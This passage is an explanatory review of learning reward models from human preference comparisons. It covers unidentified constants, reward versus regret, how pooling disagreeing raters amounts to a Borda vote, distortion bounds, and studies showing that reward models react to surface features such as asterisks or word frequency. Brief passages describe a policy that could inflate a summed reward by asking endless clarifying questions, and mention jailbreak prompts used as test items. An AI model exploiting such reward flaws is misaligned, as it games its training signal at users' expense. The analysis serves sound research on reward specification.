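Nguyen represents the real listener as a table with a row for every intention and a column for every output. Each cell gives the probability that the listener infers that intention from that output. A reward model captures only the row for the target intention, $z^*$, so a writer can't use it to learn which other intentions the listener might infer.

To see what is missing, give the two summaries of the loan post new and rounder numbers. Two listeners both infer "faithful summary" from A with probability 0.8 and from B with probability 0.4:

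| Inferred intention | Listener 1, from A | Listener 1, from B | Listener 2, from A | Listener 2, from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a faithful summary | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Make the brother look bad | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hide who is involved | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If raters choose in proportion to the first row, A wins 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, of the time with either listener. Unlimited comparisons would never tell the two listeners apart. Yet they call for different revisions of B. For Listener 1 the writer should add details, and for Listener 2 the writer should tone down the complaint. Nguyen makes the same point about a summary that gets 6 out of 10, a grade that doesn't show whether the summary should be more concise, more faithful or both. He allows that a language model could learn to reason about such things in other ways, for instance by imitating written records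 of human thought. (Some newer reward models also give reasons for their scores.)

Nguyen's description, if anything, overstates what comparisons reveal, because they don't determine even the one row. If both probabilities were halved, to 0.4 and 0.2, A would still win 67% of the time, and the same is true at 0.08 and 0.04. The score is the logarithm of the listener's probability plus a constant, so halving the probabilities just subtracts 0.69 from both scores. The unknown constant is the overall level of the listener's probabilities for that post, and without it we can't tell whether readers usually recognise A as a faithful summary or hardly ever do. The data does limit how high B's probability can be, since if A is twice as likely as B to convey the intention, B can't convey it more than half the time.

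The conclusion that A is "twice as likely" also depends on an assumption about how raters turn what they understand into a choice. If they chose in proportion to the square root of the listener's probability, a listener with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would also produce a 67% majority for A, even though A would be four times as likely.

In principle, a second question could recover the level. Suppose raters also say which summary looks more like something other than a faithful summary, and choose each one in proportion to the probability that it is something else. For the original listeners, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, so raters choose B 75% of the time. For the listener with 0.4 and 0.2, they are 0.6 and 0.8, so raters choose B only 57% of the time. The second question therefore distinguishes listeners who answer the first the same way. Real raters would probably treat the second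 question as the reverse of the first, though, and pick B 67% of the time. It would be simpler to ask a sample of readers what they thought the writer was trying to do.

### Which results carry over to whole texts

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Skalse and colleagues apply this idea to rewards by grouping all the reward functions that would produce the same data. A learner can end up with any function in the group that matches its data. This is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use, so whether comparisons are enough depends on how the developer wants to use the score.

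Most of their theorems concern tasks with many steps, such as steering a robot, but summarisation fits the framework as a one-step task. The post is the starting point and the whole summary is the action. They prove that noisy comparisons between complete courses of action determine the reward except for certain changes. In a one-step task, the only such change is adding the same constant to the reward for every starting point. The theorem allows comparisons between different starting points, but summarisation raters only compare summaries of the same post, so their comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each post.

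Another of their theorems shows that comparisons can determine even the shared constant if raters can compare any two fragments of behaviour, including a single step with no step at all. An empty fragment earns exactly zero, which fixes the zero point of the scale. Text has no equivalent, because an empty summary need not be worth zero.

These proofs assume unlimited data and a correct model of the noise, which Skalse and colleagues say are both unrealistic. The 2020 study had one judgement for most pairs, so the network had to use similar pairs to estimate what share of raters would choose each summary.

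### Reward or regret

The usual model of preference in multi-step tasks assumes that people add up the rewards in each stretch of behaviour and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because the car hasn't hit the wall yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

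They propose that people respond to regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V^{*}(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V^{*}(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^{*}$ is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that point on. The speeding car has high regret because its end position is so bad.

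To test this, the researchers taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid and asked which of two short routes they preferred. In 1,812 choices by 50 people, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This advantage is clear but modest, and it comes from participants who had already learned the rewards in dollars. The researchers also prove that regret-based preferences always identify the best behaviour, which preferences based on summed reward sometimes fail to do.

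The reward and regret models predict the same preferences between two finished summaries of one post. Knox and colleagues note that the models coincide when both options have the same start, predictable steps and a final end, and the two summaries meet these conditions. The best possible summary is the same for both, so its score cancels in the comparison. The two models' scores therefore differ only by a constant for each post, which the comparisons leave open. Under the regret model, the best possible summary of each post scores 0 and all others score below it. If that summary would have scored 2.0 under the reward model, A moves from 1.1 to −0.9 and B from 0.3 to −1.7, and the gap stays at 0.8.

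*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) observes that chatbot developers learn a score for each reply and then train the policy on one reply at a time, as if the rest of the conversation didn't matter, and calls this choice unexplained. The choice makes sense if the score reflects regret, because the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account. The algorithm is the same whether the score is read as reward or as regret, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that the main method for fine-tuning language models follows from either reading.

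The difference between the readings matters if a developer adds up the scores over a conversation. Suppose raters like a reply that asks a sensible clarifying question, and the reward model gives it a score of 2. Training a policy to maximize the total would then encourage it to keep asking questions, because each one adds 2 points. If the best reply at every turn scored 0, extra turns would not raise the total. Knox and colleagues predicted from this kind of effect whether using the learned score as a reward would help or hurt performance in small grid worlds. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction.

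| Issue | Scoring one whole text | Tasks with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown constant | One per prompt, no effect on the choice between outputs | Can make a system prolong or cut short a task |
| Noiseless choices | Reveal only the order of outputs | May not reveal the best behaviour |
| Summed reward or regret | Same predictions, different zero | Different predictions |
| Weight on later rewards | Doesn't arise | Comparisons of single steps can't reveal it under summed reward |

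### When a ranking is enough

None of this matters for best-of-N selection, because it chooses among outputs to the same prompt and depends only on the order of their scores.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy, because the term $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant. The paper's method picks a constant for convenience, so that an output scores 0 if training leaves its probability unchanged. The unit of the reward still matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, $\beta$. A policy trained on the choices of more consistent raters will therefore favour high-scoring outputs more strongly at the same $\beta$.

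The unit also matters because a policy can't learn a separate habit for every post. Suppose it must either always or never add "according to the poster" to accusations. On nine posts out of ten the phrase is slightly clumsy, and 55% of raters prefer the summary without it, a gap of 0.2 each time. On the tenth it prevents a serious false claim. If 95% of raters notice and choose the summary with the phrase, the gap is 2.9, which outweighs the combined 1.8 from the other nine. If only 80% do, the gap is 1.4 and the policy learns to drop the phrase, even though the false claim is just as harmful.

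Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only wins and losses can always find the best model when there are trade-offs like this. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the shortfall can be large in the worst case, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons. They doubt that developers can rely on noise to make up the shortfall, because developers can't check the assumed link between noise and strength of preference.

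One of their results applies to the listener interpretation, which they don't discuss. They consider raters who choose each output in proportion to its value, which is the listener formula if the value is the probability that a reader infers the intention. Suppose the best available summaries of two posts convey the intention with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.02, and the alternatives with 0.4 and 0.01. The gap in log probability is 0.69 for both posts. But choosing the better summary helps 40 more readers in 100 understand the first post, and only one more understand the second. A developer who wants as many readers as possible to understand can't tell from the comparisons which post's summary matters more. According to Zhao and colleagues, a few absolute ratings would remove most of the worst-case loss.

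Developers also use reward models to pick training examples from a large pool, which means comparing scores across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four responses each, keeping the 30% of responses that each model scored highest. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random selection would average 2.83, and the reward models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33. Subtracting from each score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt left every ranking within a prompt intact, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33.

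So the constants contained useful information, even though comparisons within a prompt don't determine them. The three models trained on comparisons lost 0.15 to 0.33, at least as much as the three trained on ratings, apart from a near tie. This is probably because a network uses the same features for every prompt. If accuracy raises the score wherever it appears, a prompt with mostly accurate responses will get high scores overall. The pattern was similar but weaker for news summaries. For five of the six models, the selected summaries covered less key content when the constants were removed, though one of the five drops could have been chance.

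Networks tend to do this, which is helpful, but the data doesn't guarantee it. On a second dataset, where human ratings hardly varied from prompt to prompt, differences between prompts still accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores. For five of the six models, a score cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% in the second dataset. Small reward models that were also trained to match each prompt's average rating selected responses about 0.1 points better than those selected by models trained without that target, but they ranked responses within a prompt slightly less accurately.

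## Whose judgement does the score represent when raters disagree?

If 60% of raters choose one summary over another, all the raters may lean slightly towards it, or 60% may strongly prefer it while the rest strongly dislike it. The reward model learns from the same 60% either way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. The obvious example is who the rater was. Other examples are whether the rater acted as a reader, a judge or a deputy, lapses of attention, and differences in the instructions.

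In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This makes it slightly better for most students but much worse for those who need the grant.

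### Why pooling amounts to a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a developer fits one Bradley–Terry score to all raters' comparisons, the score ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. The result holds when every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the score can take any value for any output.

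The proof is short. Raising one output's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to the difference between the wins the model predicts for that output and the wins it actually gets. At the best fit, this difference must be zero for every output $y$:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The right side is $y$'s total win rate. If we count each output as tying with itself, which adds ½ to both sides, the left side becomes the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every output. So an output with a higher total win rate must have a higher score. The predictions have to match these totals, but not the result for any particular pair.

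In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. They also give a version for unequal sampling, in which a win counts for more against an output that is sampled often.

### A listener who matches nobody

Suppose raters compare three new summaries of the post about the unpaid loan. A covers everything but includes an invented detail, B is accurate and nearly complete, and C is accurate but thinner. Sixty per cent of raters care mainly about coverage, and the other 40% find the invented detail unacceptable. The first two rows of the table show how much each group values each summary. The rest of the table is based on the assumption that raters always choose the summary they value more.

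| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of raters | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Utility to 40% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Total win rate | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Fitted score, with A set to 0 | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its win rates total 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its win rates total 1.4. B therefore gets the highest score, and the reward model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. More data wouldn't correct this, because no set of three scores fits the win rates for all three pairs.

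The fitted scores rank the summaries B, A, C. The first group of raters ranks them A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A, so the reward model's ranking matches no rater's.

The score doesn't represent the average reader's judgement either. Suppose each utility is the probability that a reader infers the writer's intention. A then conveys the intention to 60 readers in 100 and C to 84, but A's score is 1.24 higher. C's score is low because everyone slightly prefers B to C, and a slight preference lowers C's score as much as an overwhelming one.

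The example depends on raters always choosing their favourite. The listener interpretation instead assumes that they choose summaries in proportion to how strongly each conveys the intention, so a rater with values of 1 and 0.9 chooses the first only 53% of the time. Under this assumption, the total win rates are 0.65 for A, 1.21 for B and 1.14 for C, and the score ranks the summaries in the same order as average utility. The assumption, which Nguyen's account already requires, can therefore prevent this problem, though it doesn't guarantee the right order in general.

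Pooling can also reverse a ranking on which the majority and the average agree. Xing's example of uneven attention showed such a reversal, and Siththaranjan and colleagues produce one from differences in taste alone. In their example, an option with a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest scores below an option worth at most 3 to anyone, because the second option wins more often against a third option.

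Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. That seems a reasonable way to choose a summary for a mixed audience, although critics say the rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

### What else can change the winner

The Borda count of a summary depends on which other summaries it was compared with. If the developer had never included C, A would have come out ahead of B by 0.41, even though nobody's opinion of A or B would have been different.

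Near-copies have a similar effect. If the language model writes four versions of A that differ only in phrasing, and raters split evenly between them, each version's total win rate is 2.7 and B's is 2.6, so A moves into first place. This matters in practice because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives outputs in crowded regions less weight in training. The developer then has to decide how similar two outputs must be to count as near-copies.

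Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which scores each option by how many rivals it beats by majority. In the example, A beats both its rivals, so it gets the highest score.

The theorem's third condition also fails in practice, because a real network computes every score from the same parameters and so can't choose each output's score independently. In an unrestricted fit, an output that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. As an extreme case, suppose a reward model can detect only length. If raters prefer the longer summary in most pairs, the model will score longer summaries higher even in a pair where every rater prefers the shorter one.

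Raters may also have a reason to lie. If a little over a third of the 60% who like A best falsely said that they prefer C to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Paid raters rarely care enough about the result to do this, but customers or forum users might. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that remove this incentive, such as following the preferences of a randomly drawn participant. Their results assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

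### How much average welfare can pooling lose?

No method can always recover an option's average value to a population from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two options, the first of which is worth 0 to everyone. If the second is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, it is better on average than the first. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, it is worse on average. Raters split evenly in both cases, so their comparisons can't distinguish one case from the other.

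Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large the loss can be. They give every rater a separate set of utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that each rater chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry rule:

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ chooses } y_1) = \sigma\big(k\,[u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $k$ measures how consistently raters choose the output they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which in RLHF usually means the weight of the KL penalty.) They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

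$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

For a pooled score without a KL penalty, the distortion is at most the square of this.

| $k$ | How often a rater picks an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens out. Once a rater is nearly certain to choose an output, caring about it more hardly raises the probability of choosing it. In the worst case they construct, a small minority values one output at 1 and every other output at 0, while the majority values that output at 0 and all the others at some tiny amount. Gölz and colleagues set the group sizes so that raters split evenly on every pair, so nobody can tell from the data which output the minority badly wants.

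Limiting how far the policy may move from the base model makes the worst case much worse for RLHF, whose distortion can then grow exponentially in $k$. If raters nearly always compare outputs A and B with a third output C, which the base model almost never writes, the scores of A and B mostly reflect how each does against C, even though the policy has to choose between A and B.

That result made RLHF look worse than it probably is. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the outputs raters compare and those the base model writes. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores has distortion that grows only in proportion to $k$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. So developers can avoid much of the loss by asking raters to compare the kind of outputs the base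 model produces.

Gölz and colleagues also study Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves the lowest worst-case distortion any method can guarantee. It uses no score and trains a policy whose outputs are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other permitted policy. It can still do worse than the pooled score in a particular case. With the always-consistent raters of the summary example and no KL limit, Nash learning would write only A, because A beats both of the other summaries. A's average utility is 0.60, while the pooled score would pick B, whose average utility is 0.94.

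Losses on real ratings are much smaller than these limits. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results on held-out people's ratings. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they divided the group's welfare under its best fixed mix of coffees by its welfare under the policy.

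| Policy | Average ratio for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Same mix for everyone, trained by Nash learning | 1.28 |
| Coffees served at random | 1.12 |
| Mix depends on the person's groups | 1.08 |

Training one policy for everyone raised the population's average welfare, but left the worst-off group further behind than random service did. The researchers had picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, so a ratio of 1.28 may be higher than usual, and they didn't test a Bradley–Terry reward model. Still, the experiment shows the value of giving the policy some of the missing context. A developer who knows something about the reader can aim for that reader's judgement instead of a pooled one.

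### A distribution instead of a number

Often nobody has recorded the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train reward models that give each output a distribution of scores, wide where raters' judgements conflict and narrow where they agree. One version produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts that raters choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1) - \mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

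where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. At first the network could predict from the prompt which standard the raters had used, because the prompts in the harmlessness part mostly tried to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the other one.

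They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with human raters about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. "Low end" means the researchers scored each output by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

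| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

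When the researchers used the mean of the predicted distribution, both versions chose the harmful response more often than the single score did. The improvement came from using the low end of the distribution instead, which marks an output down if some of the judgements behind it are likely to be very unfavourable. With the categorical version, failures fell from 47 of the 187 pairs to 25, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped by two percentage points.

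The distributions did reveal the mixture. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between outputs rather than from the spread within each output's distribution. For the version with a mean and deviation, this share was 0.89 when it was trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 on harmlessness alone and 0.53 on both.

The experiment used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and the researchers deliberately made the conflict severe. Using the low end is also a choice about whose judgement should count, because it gives people with strong objections something close to a veto. That works better for judging harmful answers than for judging summaries, where someone will dislike almost any style.

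The formula also treats the scores of two outputs as independent draws, although the same person judges both. The distribution may show that people disagree about A and about C, but not whether the same people dislike both.

### When one score is enough

Pooling raters' judgements makes sense if the raters share a standard and differ mainly through error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled score then ranks outputs by their average utility, provided the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, and that distribution meets mild conditions on its shape. The pooled score can tolerate unreliable individual judgements in that case, because errors in different directions cancel out over many comparisons. A separate score for each rater would mostly reproduce that rater's mistakes.

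Summarisation probably comes closer to this than most tasks. In the 2020 study, the researchers settled most of their own disagreements by discussing them, which suggests that many were oversights. But pooling judgements can't cancel errors that most raters share, such as overlooking a false claim in a fluent summary.

If each rater makes only one comparison, the data can't show whether disagreement comes from error or from a real difference in standards. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population of indifferent raters and one divided into two equal, opposed camps produce the same even split. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person judged each pair many times, the results would reveal that person's utilities, apart from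 a constant.

A simple version is to show some raters the same pair twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. Suppose 60% of all judgements favour the first summary. The table gives the expected agreement in three invented cases.

| Raters | One rater, asked twice | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| All choose the first summary with probability 0.6 | 52% | 52% |
| 60% choose it with probability 0.9, and 40% with probability 0.15 | 79% | 52% |
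| 60% always choose it, and 40% never do | 100% | 52% |

Agreement between different raters is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The difference between the two columns is exactly twice the variance of the raters' individual probabilities. When this difference is close to zero, a single score loses little information about that pair, but when it is large, the developer is averaging over people who would give the same conflicting answers if asked again.

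A stable difference between raters may come from mistakes rather than values. Some raters may have misread the instructions, and others may miss the same kind of error every time. To find out, the developer could point out the invented detail in A to everyone who chose it and ask again. Raters who had overlooked it would switch to B, while those who care more about coverage would stay with A.

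## Do trained reward models respond to meaning or to surface features?

Preference comparisons limit what a reward model can learn, but they don't show what a particular network has learned. If a reward model's score measured how well an output conveys an intention, it would change with the request and stay about the same when someone reworded the output without changing its meaning. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on small open models that score answers to general questions.

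### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Scoring every token is certain to find each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, including ones no tester would think to try. The method only works for single tokens because there are far too many longer answers to score.

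Two of the models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and ranked "sonder" near the top, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this happens because such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data. If so, the scores reflect the contexts in which the words appeared more than their meaning.

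The study also compared ten reward models with a human ranking of more than 7,000 people, things and ideas, taken from a website where volunteers choose the higher-ranked of two items. On average, two models put a pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time (a rank correlation of 0.55), while a model and the human ranking agreed on about 65% of pairs (0.29). The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" came about 200th for the volunteers and about 6,600th for the models. Some disagreement between the models and the volunteers is expected, because the volunteers weren't a representative sample, saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. The disagreement between models is harder to justify, because all ten were given the same question and developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable.

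When the question asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, words with negative associations got higher scores, so the models do take account of the question. But many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both, so the second ranking wasn't simply the first reversed. Scores also separated positive words more finely when the question asked for the best thing (in nine of the ten models), and negative words more finely when it asked for the worst (in five). Christian and colleagues compare this to how people choose holidays, giving more weight to a trip's attractions when deciding which to take and to its drawbacks when deciding which to cancel. A model of human judgement could reasonably do the same.

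A preference for common words fits the listener interpretation less well. On every question, at least seven of the ten models gave higher scores to more frequent words. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". In Nguyen's account, the base speaker already supplies habit, and the listener should add only what a reader would infer. If the score also rises with frequency, the policy counts habit twice. For example, if a word that is ten times as common gets 0.1 more from the reward model and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ideal policy would favour it by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7, on top of the base model's factor of 10. A defender of the listener interpretation could reply that readers understand common words more easily, and these data can't rule that out.

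The clearest surface effect appeared when the researchers searched for answers a few tokens long that the Gemma-based model scored highly. On the original question, "LOVE" scored 4.6, and the same word between pairs of asterisks scored 9.0. If we read the gap as log odds, the model predicts that 99% of raters would prefer the version with asterisks. Asterisks mark bold type in many chatbots' answers, so raters may like them a little, but surely not enough for 99% to prefer that version.

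### Freedom or love

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored words with the same ten models on 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. They used word lists from psychology for agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family"). On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On negative questions the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

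The same difference was present before any preference training. Gemma and Llama themselves, as ordinary language models, assign probabilities to agency and communion words in the same lopsided way. To check that they hadn't simply picked a convenient pair of categories, the researchers looked for the tokens on which the two language models differ most. With $p$ as the probability of a token under Gemma and $q$ as its probability under Llama, they calculated

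$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Each token's score is its average probability under Gemma and Llama, multiplied by the log of the ratio of its Llama probability to its Gemma probability. Up to a constant and a scale, the log ratio is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, according to the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF. Multiplying by the average probability keeps tokens that are very unlikely under both models from scoring high. A token with probabilities of 0.05 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama scores 0.63, while one with probabilities of one in ten billion and one in a million scores almost zero, even though its ratio is a thousand times larger. Out of some 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended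 to grow with model size.

The researchers also trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The choice between two datasets made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. They tried between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and the two models became close only with roughly 100,000. That many weren't enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leans towards communion even more than Gemma. A large gap also remained in another team's models after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had deliberately preserved part of the base model's behaviour during training, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models.

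A preference for freedom over love is plainly a response to meaning, but the raters' choices don't explain it, because both networks learned from the same ones. At least one network therefore misrepresents the raters, and anyone who treats the score as a model of a listener has to ask where that listener's values came from. Murthy and colleagues found something similar in policies, where the starting model mattered more than the preference data.

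It is less clear how far this applies to summaries. The 2020 summarisation model learned from about 65,000 comparisons, fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to close their gap, but all of them were about summaries. Hardly any ordinary preference data concerns one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the scores for those answers depend on the base model. The base model presumably has less influence where there are many relevant comparisons.

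### Removing or changing the prompt

A more direct test is to remove the request, as *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did with models that score solutions to mathematics problems. These models learned from labels marking solutions or steps as correct or incorrect, not from preferences, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is right. The researchers deleted the question, swapped it for another or replaced its numbers with random ones, and measured how much the scores changed. Deleting the question changed the scores least, swapping it changed them more, and replacing the numbers changed them most, particularly on simple word problems.

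They also used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four problem sets. The first model chose among 16 solutions from a strong mathematics model, and the other two chose among 8 from a weak general model. An outcome model judges the whole solution, and a process model judges its steps.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork, 1.5B | Llama outcome model, 8B | Llama process model, 8B |
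|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Solution and its question | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution alone | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution and another question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models check whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem. The last row doesn't fit that conclusion very well. With the Llama models, swapping the question eliminated the whole benefit of selection, which wouldn't happen if the score didn't depend on the question. Deleting the question also removed 3 of the 10.4 points the Llama outcome model had gained.

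A simpler explanation is that a solution usually repeats the information it needs from the question. "Sam has 12 apples and gives away 5, so he has 7" is easy to check without the problem, but it is wrong if the problem says Sam has 15 apples. A careful human reader would show the same pattern. Summaries are different, because nobody can tell from a summary alone whether it is faithful to the post.

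### The same test on preference models

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested an open reward model for general preferences. They took pairs of responses from its training data, replaced their prompts with others from the same data, and recalculated the gap between the two scores. On average, the gaps stayed near their original values. The training loss allows this because nearly every comparison has its own pair of responses, so a network can reduce the loss by learning which kinds of text win, without learning what each text was supposed to answer.

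The researchers split each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. They define the prompt-free part $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ as the number that makes the two responses come out even, averaged over the prompts that might have produced them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \Delta_{\text{free}}\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the model scores summary A above summary B by 0.8 when it is given the post about the unpaid loan, by 0.6 when it is given a second post and by 0.4 when it is given a third. If the three posts count equally, the prompt-free part of A's lead is the average, 0.6, and only the remaining 0.2 of the 0.8 lead depends on the loan post.

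But the posts wouldn't count equally, because the method weights each prompt by how likely it was to lead to these two responses. Only one post could plausibly have led to two summaries about a brother, a $2,000 loan and a Sunday dinner, so the average would come almost entirely from that post. The method would then label the whole 0.8 as prompt-free, even if it came entirely from comparing the summaries with the post. The split makes more sense for responses that could answer many prompts.

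Their training experiments are easier to interpret. In one, they added reversed copies of comparisons to the data. If the longer response had originally won, the copy's prompt also asked for the shortest possible response, and the shorter one won. A network that used this request could learn both sets without conflict. But ordinary training produced a 1-billion-parameter model that leaned towards the originally rejected responses, apparently because length alone predicted the winner in the copies. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original data. Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap brought it back to 51.6%. With ordinary data and an 8-billion-parameter model, the same technique raised accuracy from 72% to 82%, so standard training probably fails to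 teach the model some of the ways preferences depend on the prompt.

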